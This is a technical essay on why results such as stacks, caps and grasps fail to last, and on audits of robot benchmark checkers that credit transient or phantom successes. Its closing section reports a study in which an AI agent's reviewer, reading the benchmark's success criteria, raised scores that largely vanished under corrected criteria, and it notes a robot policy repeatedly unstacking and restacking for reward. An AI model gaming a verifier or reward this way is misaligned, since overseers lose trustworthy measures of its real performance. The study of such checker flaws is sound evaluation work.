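This condition applies to a square thread. Most threads have angled faces, which add some friction. A standard 10 mm bolt has a pitch of 1.5 mm and a mean thread diameter of 9 mm, so its slope is about 0.05. A bottle cap with a 4 mm pitch and a 27 mm thread has nearly the same slope. Friction coefficients for steel or plastic are usually at least twice that, so both parts lock.

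Preload does not appear in the condition because it increases the push down the ramp and the friction in the same proportion. A barely tightened cap is as self-locking as a tight one, so neither turns while the bottle stands on a shelf, but they differ in how much load they can take.

Packaging engineers usually judge a cap by its removal torque, the twist needed to start unscrewing it, and compare this with the application torque used to tighten it. Suppose that the threads and the liner have the same friction coefficient, and let $R$ be the sum of the radii at which they rub. With preload $F$, the two torques are

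$$T_{\text{on}} = F\left(\mu R + \frac{p}{2\pi}\right) \qquad T_{\text{off}} = F\left(\mu R - \frac{p}{2\pi}\right)$$

The thread's ramp resists tightening and assists loosening. With $\mu = 0.2$, $R = 26$ mm and a 4 mm pitch, the removal torque is 22 percent below the application torque even before the cap has lost any preload. Published "torque loss" figures can include this difference, so they do not directly measure the loss of clamping force.

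### Vibration

Self-locking relies on friction to resist rotation. Friction opposes the direction of sliding, so when vibration makes the threads slide sideways, little friction is left to stop them turning. Junker's *New Criteria for Self-Loosening of Fasteners Under Vibration* (1969) set out a theory of this process and described a new test machine that could compare the performance of any locking device. His *Criteria for self loosening of fasteners under vibration* (1972) reported that even properly preloaded fasteners rotate loose as soon as they slip both in the threads and under the head or nut.

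Morten Schiff, who runs the test-equipment company Vibrationmaster, explains that slip leaves an "off-torque" proportional to the pitch and the clamping force, the $Fp/2\pi$ term above. If this torque exceeds the remaining friction under the head or nut, the fastener turns. High preload increases the off-torque, but it also makes slip harder to start. If the friction coefficient between the clamped plates is 0.15, they begin to slide under a sideways force of 3 kN at a preload of 20 kN, but under only 750 N at a preload of 5 kN. An under-tightened bolt can therefore work loose under loads that would not move a tight one.

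Later tests have tried to find the critical sideways displacement or force above which a bolted joint loosens by itself under constant conditions. İnce and Güden (2021), in *An Experimental and Comparative Study of the Self-Loosening of Bolted-Joints*, moved joints sideways with an amplitude of 0.45 mm on a Junker test bench and compared analytic models with the displacement at which loosening began. Eberhard (2020), in *Transfer of methods for determining parameters of self-loosening for tests*, examined whether similar methods work on another rig, using 8 mm and 12 mm bolts with short clamping lengths. Below the critical value, waiting longer should make little difference to this kind of loosening.

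Above that level, bolts can loosen very fast. According to *Expert Test Services*, a page from the fastener company Bossard, a Junker test can compare in 30 seconds how well fasteners hold their clamping force. A bolt that would stay tight for years on a bench may therefore lose its clamping force in half a minute on a shaking machine.

The type of load matters as well as its strength. Schiff, whose company offers an alternative method, criticizes the Junker test for forcing the joint through a full displacement, since a joint in service might never slip that far. Eccles found that prevailing-torque nuts, which have a built-in feature that adds friction, could keep turning until they came off if a force also pulled along the bolt during sideways slip. Such detachments had caused several accidents, but investigators had not understood why the nuts came off, partly because the standard test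 could not reproduce the failure.

### Liners and plastics that relax

A plastic cap can lose preload without turning. The stress inside a squeezed plastic part gradually falls while the part is held in the same shape, a process called stress relaxation. The liner and cap then press less hard on the rim, although the cap looks the same as when the robot released it.

Syal (1994), in *Leakers in Gallon Size Plastic Bottles in Simulated Small Parcel Test Environment*, measured the effects of storage and shipping separately. He filled gallon bottles with water and capped them, using three opening sizes and three closure types. For each combination, one box of six bottles stood untouched for 72 hours at 72°F. Two more boxes were stored the same way, then bounced on a vibration table for 45 minutes and dropped up to ten times from 18 inches. Another two were stored for 72 hours at 100°F and high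 humidity, then shaken and dropped the same way.

The table gives the average percentage by which removal torque was below application torque. Syal counted a leaking bottle as having lost all its torque, so the fourth column gives the result recalculated from his tables without the leaking bottles.

| Opening | Untouched for 72 h | Stored, then shaken and dropped | Same, without leakers | Stored hot, then shaken and dropped |
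|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 mm | 62.5 | 72.3 | 71.7 | 79.1 |
| 38 mm | 61.5 | 70.9 | 63.5 | 85.2 |
| 63 mm | 53.8 | 64.8 | 52.1 | 78.1 |

Storage alone accounted for most of the reduction in torque. In the two larger sizes, caps on bottles that did not leak in the shipping tests kept about as much torque on average as caps that had stayed on the shelf. Heat, however, loosened even the caps that stayed sealed, and their average reduction was around 70 to 80 percent.

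None of the 54 untouched bottles leaked, even though most had lost more than half their torque, but 35 of the 216 bottles in the shipping tests did. Waiting three days for leaks would therefore not have shown whether a bottle would survive delivery. Syal concludes that the foam-lined closure leaked most often, but his tables show 13 leaks for that type and 17 for the foil-lined one.

The shape of the decline also matters when choosing how long to wait. *Measuring and Modeling the Effect of Time and Temperature on Removal Torque* (Pisuchpen, 2002) reviews a ten-day study by Greenway of plastic caps with paper-pulp liners. Removal torque fell rapidly at first and then ever more slowly, decreasing linearly with the logarithm of time. In *The Removal Torque Increment on Metal Cans Containing an Asphaltic Pruning Seal*, the torque on lined metal caps also declined logarithmically, as long as the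 sticky product had not contaminated them.

On such a curve, each tenfold increase in time brings the same additional loss. If the line starts one minute after capping, about 43 percent of the ten-day loss occurs within the first hour and 76 percent within the first day. An early measurement of force or torque, not just position, can therefore reveal a lot about the later trend. The standard method for testing caps in storage roughly follows this pattern. Mecmesin lists its measurements as immediate, then at 24 hours, 48 hours, 7 days, 14 days and 28 days.

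Two student projects at San José State University, both using 50 mL bottles and caps tightened to 12 inch-pounds, are consistent with caps losing torque quickly at first. Borchers, in *Temperature effects on torque and bottle opening*, stored capped bottles for 3 to 28 days and found little change over that period. Temperature had a larger effect. Compared with room temperature, storage at 60°C increased torque loss by 8 percent for high-density polyethylene caps and by nearly 22 percent for polypropylene caps. Cold storage reduced the loss. Bottles that cycled between hot and cold lost almost as much torque as those that stayed hot, which suggests that cooling does not restore a seal that has relaxed.

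Hajiabbasi, in *Vibration effects on torque*, shook bottles for periods from 30 minutes to 4 hours, using 150 bottles in each of three runs. Torque loss began immediately and leveled off after about three hours. Some of the immediate loss may be the ordinary difference between the torque used to tighten a cap and the torque needed to loosen it. Polyethylene caps lost more torque than polypropylene ones in this study, whereas Borchers found the reverse at every temperature, so the material that holds torque better in storage may not hold it better in transport.

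Torque is also an imperfect measure of the seal. Pisuchpen built a strain-gauge device to measure sealing force directly and found that it fell by a larger percentage than removal torque, so a cap can seem tighter than it is. One reason is that the liner may stick to the rim. In another study that Pisuchpen describes, removal torque rose for about ten days before falling, and the researchers attributed the rise to adhesion. A robot that tested this cap by trying to twist it during those ten days would have recorded an improvement while the sealing force was probably falling.

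Extrapolating from early data is also risky, because a good fit to the early part of a decline cannot rule out a later change in the material or its surroundings. Pisuchpen extrapolated to three years using fitted curves, which matched the measurements very well, whereas simple models made of springs and dampers did not.

### Pressed joints and grasps

A press-fitted pin stays in its hole because the two parts squeeze each other. The force needed to pull it out is roughly the friction coefficient times the contact pressure times the contact area. If the hole is oversized, the pin can reach the right depth with almost no pressure to hold it there.

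Grasps have a similar limit. Two fingers pressing with force $N$ each can hold an object of mass $m$ against gravity only if

$$2\mu N \ge mg$$

The documentation for MuJoCo, a physics simulator used in robotics, recommends that the gripper's maximum force times the friction coefficient be significantly greater than the object's weight. This condition concerns only sliding. An object held far from its center of mass can also rotate between the fingertips unless torsional friction or a better-shaped grip prevents it.

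An object slips immediately if the gripping force starts too low, and slips later if the force starts high enough but then relaxes below the minimum needed to hold it. Suppose a gripper holds a soft object with its fingers locked in position, and the force drops by 10 percent of its one-second value with each tenfold increase in time. If the force at one second is 1.3 times the minimum, the object slips after about three and a half minutes. If it is twice the minimum, the object slips after about 28 hours. A gripper that keeps adjusting its force would avoid this problem, but nothing restores the lost pressure in a pressed plastic joint.

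### Slip that exists only in the simulator

Simulated objects can also creep for reasons unrelated to real materials. MuJoCo's developers designed its contacts so that a larger force against a contact always produces a larger acceleration, which lets the software calculate the forces on an object from its motion. MuJoCo's *Computation* explains that this is impossible with perfectly hard contacts. If someone pushes on a wall and nothing moves, you can't tell from the motion how hard they are pushing.

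With this design, any sideways pull on a contact causes some sliding. A simulated cup can drift down through a gripper even when the friction would easily hold a real one. According to MuJoCo's software overview, users may blame insufficient friction, but that is rarely the cause. The usual remedy is to make the contact stiffer, especially against sideways motion, though the simulation may then need smaller time steps to remain stable. An optional "noslip" solver removes the sliding altogether, but it loses the mathematical properties that the original model was designed to keep and can make the simulation less robust.

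For stacks, the effect depends on the sideways load. A block resting squarely on a level surface has almost no sideways load, but a block on a tilted neighbor can creep toward the edge and eventually fall. Suppose a held object drifts at 0.1 mm per second and the checker allows a position error of 5 mm. The object moves 0.5 mm in five seconds and passes. After a minute it has moved 6 mm and fails, although a real gripper might have held it all day.

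Simulators can also miss real slow failures. Unless the designer includes a liner that relaxes, a simulated cap can keep its clamping force indefinitely, so a longer run won't show how a real cap ages.

If a simulated stack of ordinary blocks is going to topple without further disturbance, it should nearly always do so within two or three seconds of the arm withdrawing. Checking the stack then also limits the effect of artificial creep. Weak caps, bolts and pressed joints may fail only after hours of waiting or under a load that resembles their later use, though a force measurement can sometimes identify them much sooner.

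## What audits of simulated benchmarks found

An unbalanced stack falls so quickly that running the simulator for another second or two would reveal it. Many benchmarks end the episode before then, so their published success rates could include towers that were already falling. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give direct evidence of how often this happens in *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, although they were looking for all kinds of checker errors.

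An audit of 142 tasks from RoboTwin 2.0 (tasks for two-armed robots), RoboCasa365 (kitchen tasks) and RoboDojo (a general test of manipulation policies) found 61 defects in the checkers of 49 tasks. Forty of the defects let an incomplete execution pass, and 21 made the checker reject a valid one. Only three of the defects involved transient successes. But when the auditors re-scored trained policies on RoboTwin 2.0, transient successes made up more than a quarter of the false successes they corrected.

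### Searching the checkers for mistakes

Designers often validate a checker on scripted demonstrations. RoboTwin 2.0, for instance, keeps a starting layout only if its scripted expert passes the checker when starting from that layout. This confirms that the checker accepts one good way to do the task, but a trained policy may stop halfway or do the task differently.

Song and colleagues built a pipeline called SimAudit to look for errors in those untested situations. A language model reads the instruction and writes down what has to be true when the task is done. It then writes down what the checker accepts, based on the checker's code alone. In "place object stand", the task is to put an object on a stand. The code accepts any object within 3 cm of the stand horizontally, as long as both grippers have received a command to open. It doesn't check the object's height or whether the object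 touches the stand.

The model uses mismatches like this one to propose up to four states per task that the checker is expected to misjudge, and writes a short program to create each state in the unmodified simulator. In the stand example, the robot holds a mouse above the stand and commands the gripper to open. The checker returns success on the next physics step, while the mouse is still in the gripper. A separate model then reviews images of the scene without seeing the code, and rejects any state that could be reached only by teleporting an object.

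The model proposed 568 states, and the checker gave the predicted result in 183 of them. After review and the removal of duplicates, 61 remained. Two people independently confirmed all 61 and found no genuine defects in a sample of 50 that the review had rejected. False alarms therefore seem rare, but nobody knows how many defects the model failed to propose. The search cost 78 cents in model calls and took about 18 minutes per task, so it is practical to repeat on other benchmarks.

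The table sorts the defects by main cause.

| Cause | Defects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing condition | 17 | Accepts a bottle that the robot lifted but did not shake |
| Indirect signal | 16 | Reads the command to open the gripper, not the fingers |
| Unstated requirement | 15 | Rejects a digit 8 that is half a turn round |
| Loose geometry | 10 | Counts a straw lying across a cup's rim as inside the cup |
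| Transient success | 3 | Accepts a stack that is already toppling |

Running the check later would not fix most of these errors. A bottle that the robot didn't shake would still be unshaken, and the straw might still be lying across the rim. Song and colleagues also describe an earlier manual audit of LIBERO, RoboTwin and other suites that found 22 bugs and four design limitations. The examples they mention, such as unrealistic masses and tasks that a robot can pass without grasping anything, don't involve timing either.

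The method was unlikely to find many delayed failures. A model reading code can easily notice that a height test is missing, but predicting a fall requires working out the physics. The study also judges each execution by the state of the scene when the checker runs, and counts a defect only if the pictures clearly show that the checker's result is wrong. A tower standing on the last millimeter of its support would look fine in the pictures, as would a cap with too little preload. The figure of 3 in 61 describes faults that a careful reader can find in checkers, and is a poor estimate of how often robots produce results that don't last.

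### Three blocks and 60 milliseconds

The checker for the RoboTwin 2.0 task "stack blocks three" allows some offset between each block and the one below, so that a slightly untidy tower still passes. In the state that SimAudit created, every offset is within this tolerance, but the offsets run in the same direction and add up, so the stack as a whole cannot stand, as in the earlier overhang calculation.

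The checker passes the stack on the first step, and the benchmark ends the episode and records a success. Within 60 milliseconds, little more than one control step at 20 steps per second, the stack is falling and would fail the same check. The benchmark doesn't run the checker again, so the result never changes.

The blocks were within tolerance when the checker ran, so better measurement would not have helped. A tighter tolerance would have caught the failure, and a designer could calculate one for three blocks. But every task would need its own calculation, and a phone on a stand is harder to analyze. Letting the simulator run a little longer would catch the same failure without any analysis.

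### Credit that arrives too early

Stopping at the first success can also give credit to a state that is not yet correct but becomes correct later. In ten of the defects in RoboTwin 2.0, the checker records success while the gripper still holds the object. In eight of these, the checker relies on the command to open the gripper, which arrives before the fingers move. In the other two, putting bread in a skillet and bottles in a bin, the checker doesn't test for release.

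Song and colleagues continued all ten runs past the recorded success, with the gripper still commanded to open. Every object ended up where it should. Some dropped a few centimeters into a slot or onto a plate or mat, and others stayed in the receiving hand.

These runs are a reason not to assume that an early success is usually false, but ten is a small sample, and all of them came from short programs written to send the open command. A trained policy might freeze with the object in its grip, and the benchmark would record the same success. A later check would tell these cases apart. It would also have passed all ten continued runs and failed the toppling stack, so it is a better rule than distrusting early successes.

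### The one-second repair

For each defect, Song and colleagues repaired the checker without changing the task. The repaired checkers measure whether the fingers exert force on the object, rather than reading the gripper command as the originals did. They also add conditions that the instruction requires, drop conditions that it does not mention, and count a success only after all the conditions have held for one second.

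The one-second hold is a fairly short dwell window, and other benchmarks use other lengths. It did not cause competent runs to fail, since the repaired checkers still accepted 1,233 episodes by the scripted experts. Those experts are an easy test because they do each task as its designer intended. A learned policy that keeps moving an object slightly after placing it might have more trouble passing the one-second hold.

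From the mechanics, a one-second hold seems about right for blocks, because almost any small rigid stack that starts out of balance will fall within that time. Taller objects fall more slowly. The hold also won't detect a block being hit by the withdrawing arm after a second and a half, or one creeping towards an edge. It can come at any point in the run, so a tower that stands for a second and then falls still counts as a success.

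### How often trained policies are credited for results that fall

The stack was built on purpose. To find out whether policies reach such states by themselves, Song and colleagues ran five released policies on all 50 RoboTwin 2.0 tasks and scored each rollout with both the original and the repaired checkers. The robot kept going after the original checker first registered success, so a policy that lost a successful result could regain credit by restoring it.

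Across the five policies, the repairs overturned 175 successes. The largest group, 92, came from tasks such as ringing a bell or pressing a stapler, where the simulator can report contact across an air gap of up to 2 cm. Another 50, or 29 percent, were transient successes. In one task, the robot places a phone on its stand and the phone tips over within a second.

The table gives the figures for each policy. The last column is calculated from the published results by multiplying the share of original successes that the repairs overturned by the fraction of those that were transient.

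| Policy | Original success rate (%) | Overturned successes | Of which transient | Transient, as % of original successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VLA 2.0 | 93.9 | 34 | 9 | 0.9 |
| LingBot-VA | 93.1 | 8 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Evo-1 | 68.3 | 42 | 13 | 1.8 |
| X-VLA | 64.9 | 41 | 11 | 1.7 |
| π0.5 | 46.2 | 50 | 15 | 3.1 |

About 1 to 3 percent of the credited successes lasted less than a second. The share is higher for the weaker policies, perhaps because clumsy placement makes both immediate failure and a later fall more likely. Each policy had only 2 to 15 such cases, so the differences between neighboring rows could easily be due to chance.

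In some of the 50, the robot was still moving and may have knocked over the stack or phone or picked it up again. Song and colleagues do not separate these cases from unaided falls. A placement in the last second of a rollout might also miss the window because the rollout ended too soon. However, the count leaves out every result that fell after the first second and every one that the robot lost and then restored for long enough.

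The figures 3 in 61 and 50 in 175 count different things, so the gap between them is less surprising. The first counts faults in code, so a fault that spoils a hundred episodes still counts once, while the second counts episodes. RoboTwin 2.0 has only one defect with transient success as its main cause, but trained policies drop things in ways that a model reading code might not predict. The hold can catch a fall even if no one predicted it, which may be how the problem with the phone was found.

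### The 9.1 percent figure and the rankings

The original and repaired checkers in the study disagree on up to 9.1 percent of a policy's rollouts. The largest disagreement was for a policy called VPP on RoboDojo, whose success rate rose from 30.0 to 39.1 percent after the repairs. All of the changed verdicts were false failures, meaning valid executions that the original checker had rejected, often because an object was half a turn away from an orientation that the checker required but the instruction never mentioned.

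The sample is also small and far from random. Song and colleagues tested 11 RoboDojo tasks, all with a known defect, on ten layouts each, for a total of 110 episodes, so 9.1 percent is ten episodes. RoboDojo had no transient defects, and the repairs overturned none of the original successes for any of the six policies.

On RoboCasa365, the errors were mostly in the other direction. On 13 tasks with known defects, four policies' scores fell by between 1.5 and 3.8 percentage points, and two policies' scores didn't change. Two of the benchmark's 18 defects were transient successes. The breakdown of changed verdicts by cause covers only RoboTwin 2.0, so how much of the loss came from objects that fell is unknown.

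The repairs did not change the order of the policies on any of the three benchmarks. On RoboTwin 2.0, removing only the transient successes would be unlikely to change the order, because it would lower each policy's success rate by just 0.8 to 1.4 points. The two LingBot policies are the closest, at 0.8 points apart, and both would lose almost the same amount. The next smallest gap is 3.4 points.

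Researchers can therefore probably ignore transient successes on these tasks if they only want to know which policy is better, but not if they want to know how often a policy's results last. An average over all 50 tasks may also hide a problem concentrated in a few. Verdicts changed on between 4 and 19 of the tasks, depending on the policy. On the bell-ringing task, X-VLA's success rate dropped from 95 to 20 percent, though the cause was phantom contact rather than a result that failed to last.

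### Released objects that do not settle

A one-second hold starts from a success and asks whether it lasts. Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEMANIP*, start from the moment the robot lets go. Their benchmark monitors whole rollouts for unsafe behavior, and one of its rules, called release stability, requires every released object to settle. In the temporal logic notation used earlier, the rule is roughly

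$$G\left(\text{released} \rightarrow F_{[0,\,5\,\text{s}]}\,\text{settled}\right)$$

It applies whenever a grasp ends, including when the robot drops something by accident, with an exception for objects that the gripper never really left. An object counts as settled if it passes four tests at the same time:

- Something is supporting it.
- The support is suitable, so food may not come to rest on the floor.
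- Relative to the support, it is moving at less than 0.05 m/s and turning at less than 0.25 rad/s.
- The gripper is more than 1 cm away.

Checkers such as Meta-World's lack the last two tests. Measuring speed relative to the support is also sensible, because an object at rest in a moving basket is not about to fall out.

However, the formula uses $F$ where a builder would want $FG$. It requires the object to be settled at some moment within five seconds but does not require it to stay settled, so a block that comes to rest after one second and topples after three satisfies the rule.

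Huang and colleagues ran policies on 50 RoboCasa365 tasks and 40 LIBERO tasks, with 50 rollouts of each. On RoboCasa365, the release rule applied between 1.5 and 2.2 times per episode. They describe the risk of violating it per opportunity as comparable to the risk for collisions and for starting an action in unsafe conditions. In a comparison of three versions of one policy, GR00T N1.5, those two categories made up 88 percent of all opportunities, and the overall violation rate was about 5 percent. A rough but reasonable guess is therefore that a few percent of releases violate the rule.

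A violation is not always a lasting failure. Huang and colleagues found no natural cut-off in how long objects take to settle, so they chose five seconds as a matter of policy. In the long tail of slow cases, 22 percent had not settled when the recording ended, which implies that the rest had. The rule also applies to failed episodes, so its violation rate is not the share of successes that later fail.

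The more striking results cover all the safety rules together. On RoboCasa365, between 29 and 42 percent of rollouts broke at least one rule, including some that completed the task. Most of the opportunities to break a rule involve collisions, so these figures are weak evidence of whether objects stay where the robot puts them.

In the GR00T comparison, adding demonstrations of the target tasks raised the success rate from 17.8 percent to as much as 54.7 percent, and violations of the release rule became less frequent per release. This fits the RoboTwin 2.0 results, in which the stronger policies had fewer transient successes. On this limited evidence, policies that do better at a task also seem to put objects down more securely.

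### Two rules in the same benchmark

*Contact Harness* (Shan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares trained policies with a general-purpose AI model that controls a robot arm from camera images and force readings, on six simulated tasks. The simulator checks for success every 20 milliseconds. For the trained policies, the first success ends the run on every task except writing.

The stacking task counts as a success when the red cube is off the table, touching the green cube and free of the gripper. The condition includes no speed limit or waiting time, so a red cube sliding off the green one could meet all three requirements at one of those checks, much as the three overhanging blocks did.

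The AI agent, by contrast, decides when to stop, so it can disturb a cube it has already stacked, which a trained policy cannot do. This difference probably favors the trained policies, so it is unlikely to explain why the agent stacked the cubes in all ten runs and the best trained policy did so in eight.

The rule for the pivoting task is much stricter. The robot has to push a flat box against a low wall until the box stands on its narrow side, and the box must then stay still for two seconds without the robot touching it. In two of the agent's ten runs, the box fell back several times, but the agent kept pushing it up until it met the rule, so all ten runs succeeded. Without the two-second requirement, the benchmark might have counted one of the earlier attempts as a success just before the box fell.

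Even with the two-second hold, each trained policy succeeded at pivoting in eight to ten of its ten runs, and most did worse at stacking. There is no obvious reason to require the box to stay still but not the cube. The success condition for stacking came from an existing simulation suite, robosuite, while pivoting was a new task for which Shan and colleagues had to write their own.

Their tests on a physical robot use more strictly worded success criteria for both tasks. A stacked cube must remain on the base after the gripper releases it, and a pivoted object must keep its orientation after the gripper withdraws. The robot succeeded in all ten runs of each task. The criteria do not specify how long either must stay in place, so they allow a check a few seconds later or the next morning.

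The other audits would be harder to move to physical robots. SimAudit runs a benchmark's own code on exact simulated states, and the SafeManip monitors read object positions and lists of contacts that a real robot doesn't have. Huang and colleagues say that a version for hardware would need to estimate these from noisy sensors, and that their waiting times would need recalibrating against real physics. Longer simulations would not make up for the lack of physical audits, because simulated objects creep and age differently from real ones.

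## Training experiments: whether policies learn results that do not last

A policy trained without rewards can still produce successes that do not last. *Hetero-Associative Visuomotor Memory* (2026) trains policies to copy a few demonstrations and tests them in simulation on passing a cube from one gripper to the other. In 183 episodes, a policy passed the benchmark's check but failed a stricter one, which generally required the receiving gripper alone to hold the cube for half a second soon afterward. In 120 of these episodes, the robot was just slow and still held the cube ten seconds later. In the other 63, it was not holding the cube at that point, even though training had not rewarded hasty handovers.

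Reinforcement learning might make such cases more common or just fail to correct them. The most direct test is to train the same robot on the same task twice and require the result to last in only one run.

### The same task with and without a hold

Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues (2026), in *Survival Reinforcement Learning*, made this comparison in simulation. Their method scores a policy by how soon it meets a goal for $k$ steps in a row. If $T_k$ is the number of steps before that run of $k$ begins, the score is

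$$Q = -\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(T_k > t) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1-\gamma^{T_k}}{1-\gamma}\right]$$

Each step of delay subtracts a point, discounted by $\gamma$, and nothing that happens after the run of $k$ steps affects the score. With $k=1$, the robot only has to touch the goal as early as possible, so slowing down does not improve its score. The comparison sets $k$ to 20 or 32 instead, which requires no other change to the method.

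In one task, an arm pushes a cube to a target. With $k=1$, deeper neural networks raised the share of episodes in which the cube reached the target from about 40 to 90 percent. But the cube's time at the target stayed near zero out of 1,000 steps per episode, because the arm struck the cube and sent it through. With the longer hold, deeper networks also increased the time at the target. A simulated humanoid also needed the hold, because without it the robot lunged at its target and fell on arrival.

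A four-legged "ant" in a maze did well on both measures with $k=1$. This fits the earlier argument that a boundary reward favors brief results only when they are quicker or easier to produce, since four legs probably make it easy to run somewhere and stop.

The arm experiment is the clearest evidence that optimization itself can lead a policy towards brief successes. Larger networks made the policy better at earning its reward, but the successes they added did not last. This may be partly because brief successes are easier to find. *Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning on Real-Robot Hardware* (2023) notes that a pushed cube is much more likely to pass through a goal by accident than to stop there, so a robot that is still exploring will often earn its first rewards that way.

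For an episode of $H$ steps, Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the time spent at the goal:

$$\text{expected steps at the goal} \ge (1-p_k)\left(H - \mathbb{E}[\min(T_k, H)]\right)$$

Here $p_k$ is the chance of being away from the goal after completing the hold, at the worst step of the episode. If $H$ is 1,000, the hold starts at step 300 on average and $p_k$ is 0.1, the robot spends at least 630 steps at the goal. If $p_k$ is 1, the bound is zero. They find that training for an earlier hold also reduces $p_k$ in practice.

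The struck cube was moving fast when the checker counted it as a success, so a speed limit might have had much the same effect as the hold. There seems to be no equivalent experiment on towers, caps or pressed joints, where a fragile result can look finished.

Noise can also make a success short-lived. In *Vegetable Peeling*, Chen, Cousineau and colleagues (2024) trained a robot hand to turn a vegetable and then hold it firmly for a peeler. They argue that checking the vegetable's angle and the fingertips' contact is not enough, because delays and sensor noise can leave the hand oscillating around the goal. So they give the success reward only after both conditions have held for eight steps, about two-thirds of a second. The policy's observation includes the fraction of those eight steps completed so far.

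### Learning from toppled stacks

In *Good Robot!*, Hundt, Killeen and colleagues (2020) used the loss of earlier progress as a training signal. Their framework, SPOT, trained a simulated arm to stack four cubes and raised the share of trials that ended in a complete stack from 13 to 100 percent.

The robot views the table from above and chooses one action at a time. In the baseline, a successful push earns a reward of 0.1, and a successful grasp or a placement that makes the stack taller earns 1. Under the reversal rule, an action that leaves the stack shorter than it was before earns nothing, and the training program resets the scene.

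SPOT has several other parts, so the headline figure does not measure the effect of the reversal rule alone. The table shows results as the parts are added one after another, averaged over the stacking task and a second task, lining up four cubes in a row.

| Training method | Trials completed (%) |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 13 |
| With the reversal rule | 94 |
| With rewards also scaled by progress | 97 |
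| With masking and SPOT-Q as well | 99 |

Scaling by progress multiplies each reward by the fraction of the stack or row that is complete. Masking stops the robot from trying actions that are certain to fail, such as grasping at empty air. SPOT-Q also trains the robot to predict no reward for those actions.

The reversal rule accounts for 81 of the 86 points in the table. Parts added later had less room to improve the result, so the order of addition somewhat exaggerates the difference. The ablations also do not separate the effect of losing the reward from the effect of the reset.

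Much of the gain may come from discouraging the robot from undoing and repeating its own work, rather than from sturdier towers. In one baseline run, the robot kept picking up an object and putting it back in the same place. It succeeded in 99 percent of its grasps but completed no trials. Without the reversal rule, a robot can earn 2 points each time it takes the top cube off a stack and replaces it, and it can repeat this indefinitely. The rule gives no reward for removing the cube. Hundt and colleagues do not report how many reversals were collapses and how many were the robot dismantling its own stack.

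The rule can also penalize the wrong action. Suppose the robot places the second cube off-center and its next grasp knocks the cube down. The grasp earns nothing, but the bad placement keeps its reward. A further version, the trial reward, passes some of the later outcome back to earlier actions. If $r_t$ is the immediate reward for action $t$, the trial reward is

$$R_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } r_t = 0 \\ 2r_t & \text{at the last action of the trial} \\ r_t + 0.65\,R_{t+1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

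A failed action blocks later rewards from reaching the actions before it. With grasps and placements weighted equally and scaled by progress, the off-center cube in this example earns 0.5. The same placement earns about 1.7 if the robot then finishes the stack without a mistake.

The extra credit made little difference to how often the robot finished a stack. With the trial reward but no masking, it completed 96 percent of stacks. With masking and SPOT-Q it completed all of them, but with the simpler progress reward it already completed 99 percent of stacks and rows together. With a conventional discounted reward for the final result, it built no four-cube stack in 20,000 training actions, so replacing every intermediate reward with one late check may keep a policy from learning the task.

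The policies trained in simulation then completed every stacking trial on a real robot, compared with 82 percent for a policy trained on the robot itself. Each trial ended when the stack was four cubes high. The last placement was therefore the only one not tested by later actions, and Hundt and colleagues do not mention waiting before counting the stack as a success.

At least one later stacking study includes a wait. *DexLink* (2026) counts a stack of three blocks as a success only if it stands for one second after the hand releases it. The full method passed this test in 82 percent of episodes, compared with 30 percent when training episodes always started from the initial scene. This lends some support to starting some training episodes with the tower partly built.

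### Five seconds in the tray

In *Scoop-and-Toss*, Kang, Baek and Lee (2025) gave a simulated four-legged robot a scoop on one leg and a tray on its back. The robot learns to scoop up a 4 cm cube and toss it into the tray. A training episode ends in success only after the cube has stayed in the tray for five seconds. If the cube lands and then falls out, the episode can continue until a 20-second limit.

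The appendix suggests a reason for the rule, explaining that the time limit covers cases where the robot loads the object and then drops it before the five seconds are up. Such drops are plausible because the tray is only 7 cm deep, the cube rises to about 76 cm and the robot may still be moving.

It is unknown how much the five-second rule helped, because Kang and colleagues kept it in every ablation. They removed only the height reward, the distance reward and the loading bonus, each separately. The loading bonus does not depend on the rule, since it requires only that the cube's center be inside the tray. The formula suggests that the robot receives this bonus at every step, but the text does not make this clear. If it does, the robot earns more when the cube stays in the tray than when it bounces straight out. However, the bonuses would then stop once the cube had stayed for five seconds,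 which could work against retention.

The reported results also do not show whether loaded objects stayed in the tray. The robot loaded the cube in 98 percent of trials when it started in front or to the side, but a trial again counted as a success once the cube's center entered the tray. When the robot collected several objects, its reward depended on the cumulative number loaded, apparently with no deduction for an object that later fell out.

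### Humanoids that reached the pose and fell

A policy sometimes fails to learn a lasting result even when the reward favors one. One group trained simulated humanoids to adopt poses described in words, using a vision-language model to score how well images of the robot matched the description. A reader noticed that the humanoids usually fell over after reaching the pose, and asked whether the reward applied only at a particular moment.

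The researchers replied that the humanoids received a reward at every step and that the score typically dropped when one fell. A policy that stayed upright would therefore have earned more than the ones they had trained, so they attributed the falls to the optimization. Starting with short episodes and gradually lengthening them had reduced the falls, but they left this out of the final experiments because they wanted to show that standard algorithms worked.

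Their explanation is plausible, especially since gradually lengthening the episodes reduced the falls. But they gave it in an informal reply with no figures, and discounting may also have contributed, because it makes a late fall count less. A simple test is to calculate the discounted return of a rollout, from any source, in which the humanoid stays up. If that return is higher than the trained policy's, training failed to find a better solution; otherwise, the reward needs changing.

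### Scoring the same episodes twice

Two recent studies of flawed judges used designs that could test for delayed failure, although that was not their purpose. In *Learning the Task or Learning the Verifier?*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) studied an AI agent that controls robots by writing code. A second agent reviews its attempts and revises a library of skills and notes, so the learning happens in the library rather than in neural network weights. In one condition the reviewing agent reads the benchmark's success criteria, and in the other it sees only whether each attempt succeeded.

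On 16 RoboDojo tasks whose success criteria did not match their instructions, letting the agent's reviewer read the criteria raised the success rate from 27.8 to 51.6 percent. The advantage disappeared when the researchers judged the same episodes by corrected criteria. The success rate was then 45.0 percent with a reviewer that had read the original criteria and 47.2 percent with one that had not.

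One correction is to `swap_blocks`, a task in which the robot swaps the positions of blocks and presses a button. The original criteria allowed the blocks to leave their new positions after the last press, but the corrected ones require them to still be swapped at the end.

No episode passed the original criteria and failed the corrected ones, but this does not show that agents avoid exploiting the loophole, because neither library produced a success under the original criteria in 20 episodes. A separate fault in how the checker counted button presses probably made those criteria nearly impossible to meet. When the reviewing agent read the corrected criteria, the robot passed all 20 episodes, so leaving the blocks swapped was well within its abilities.

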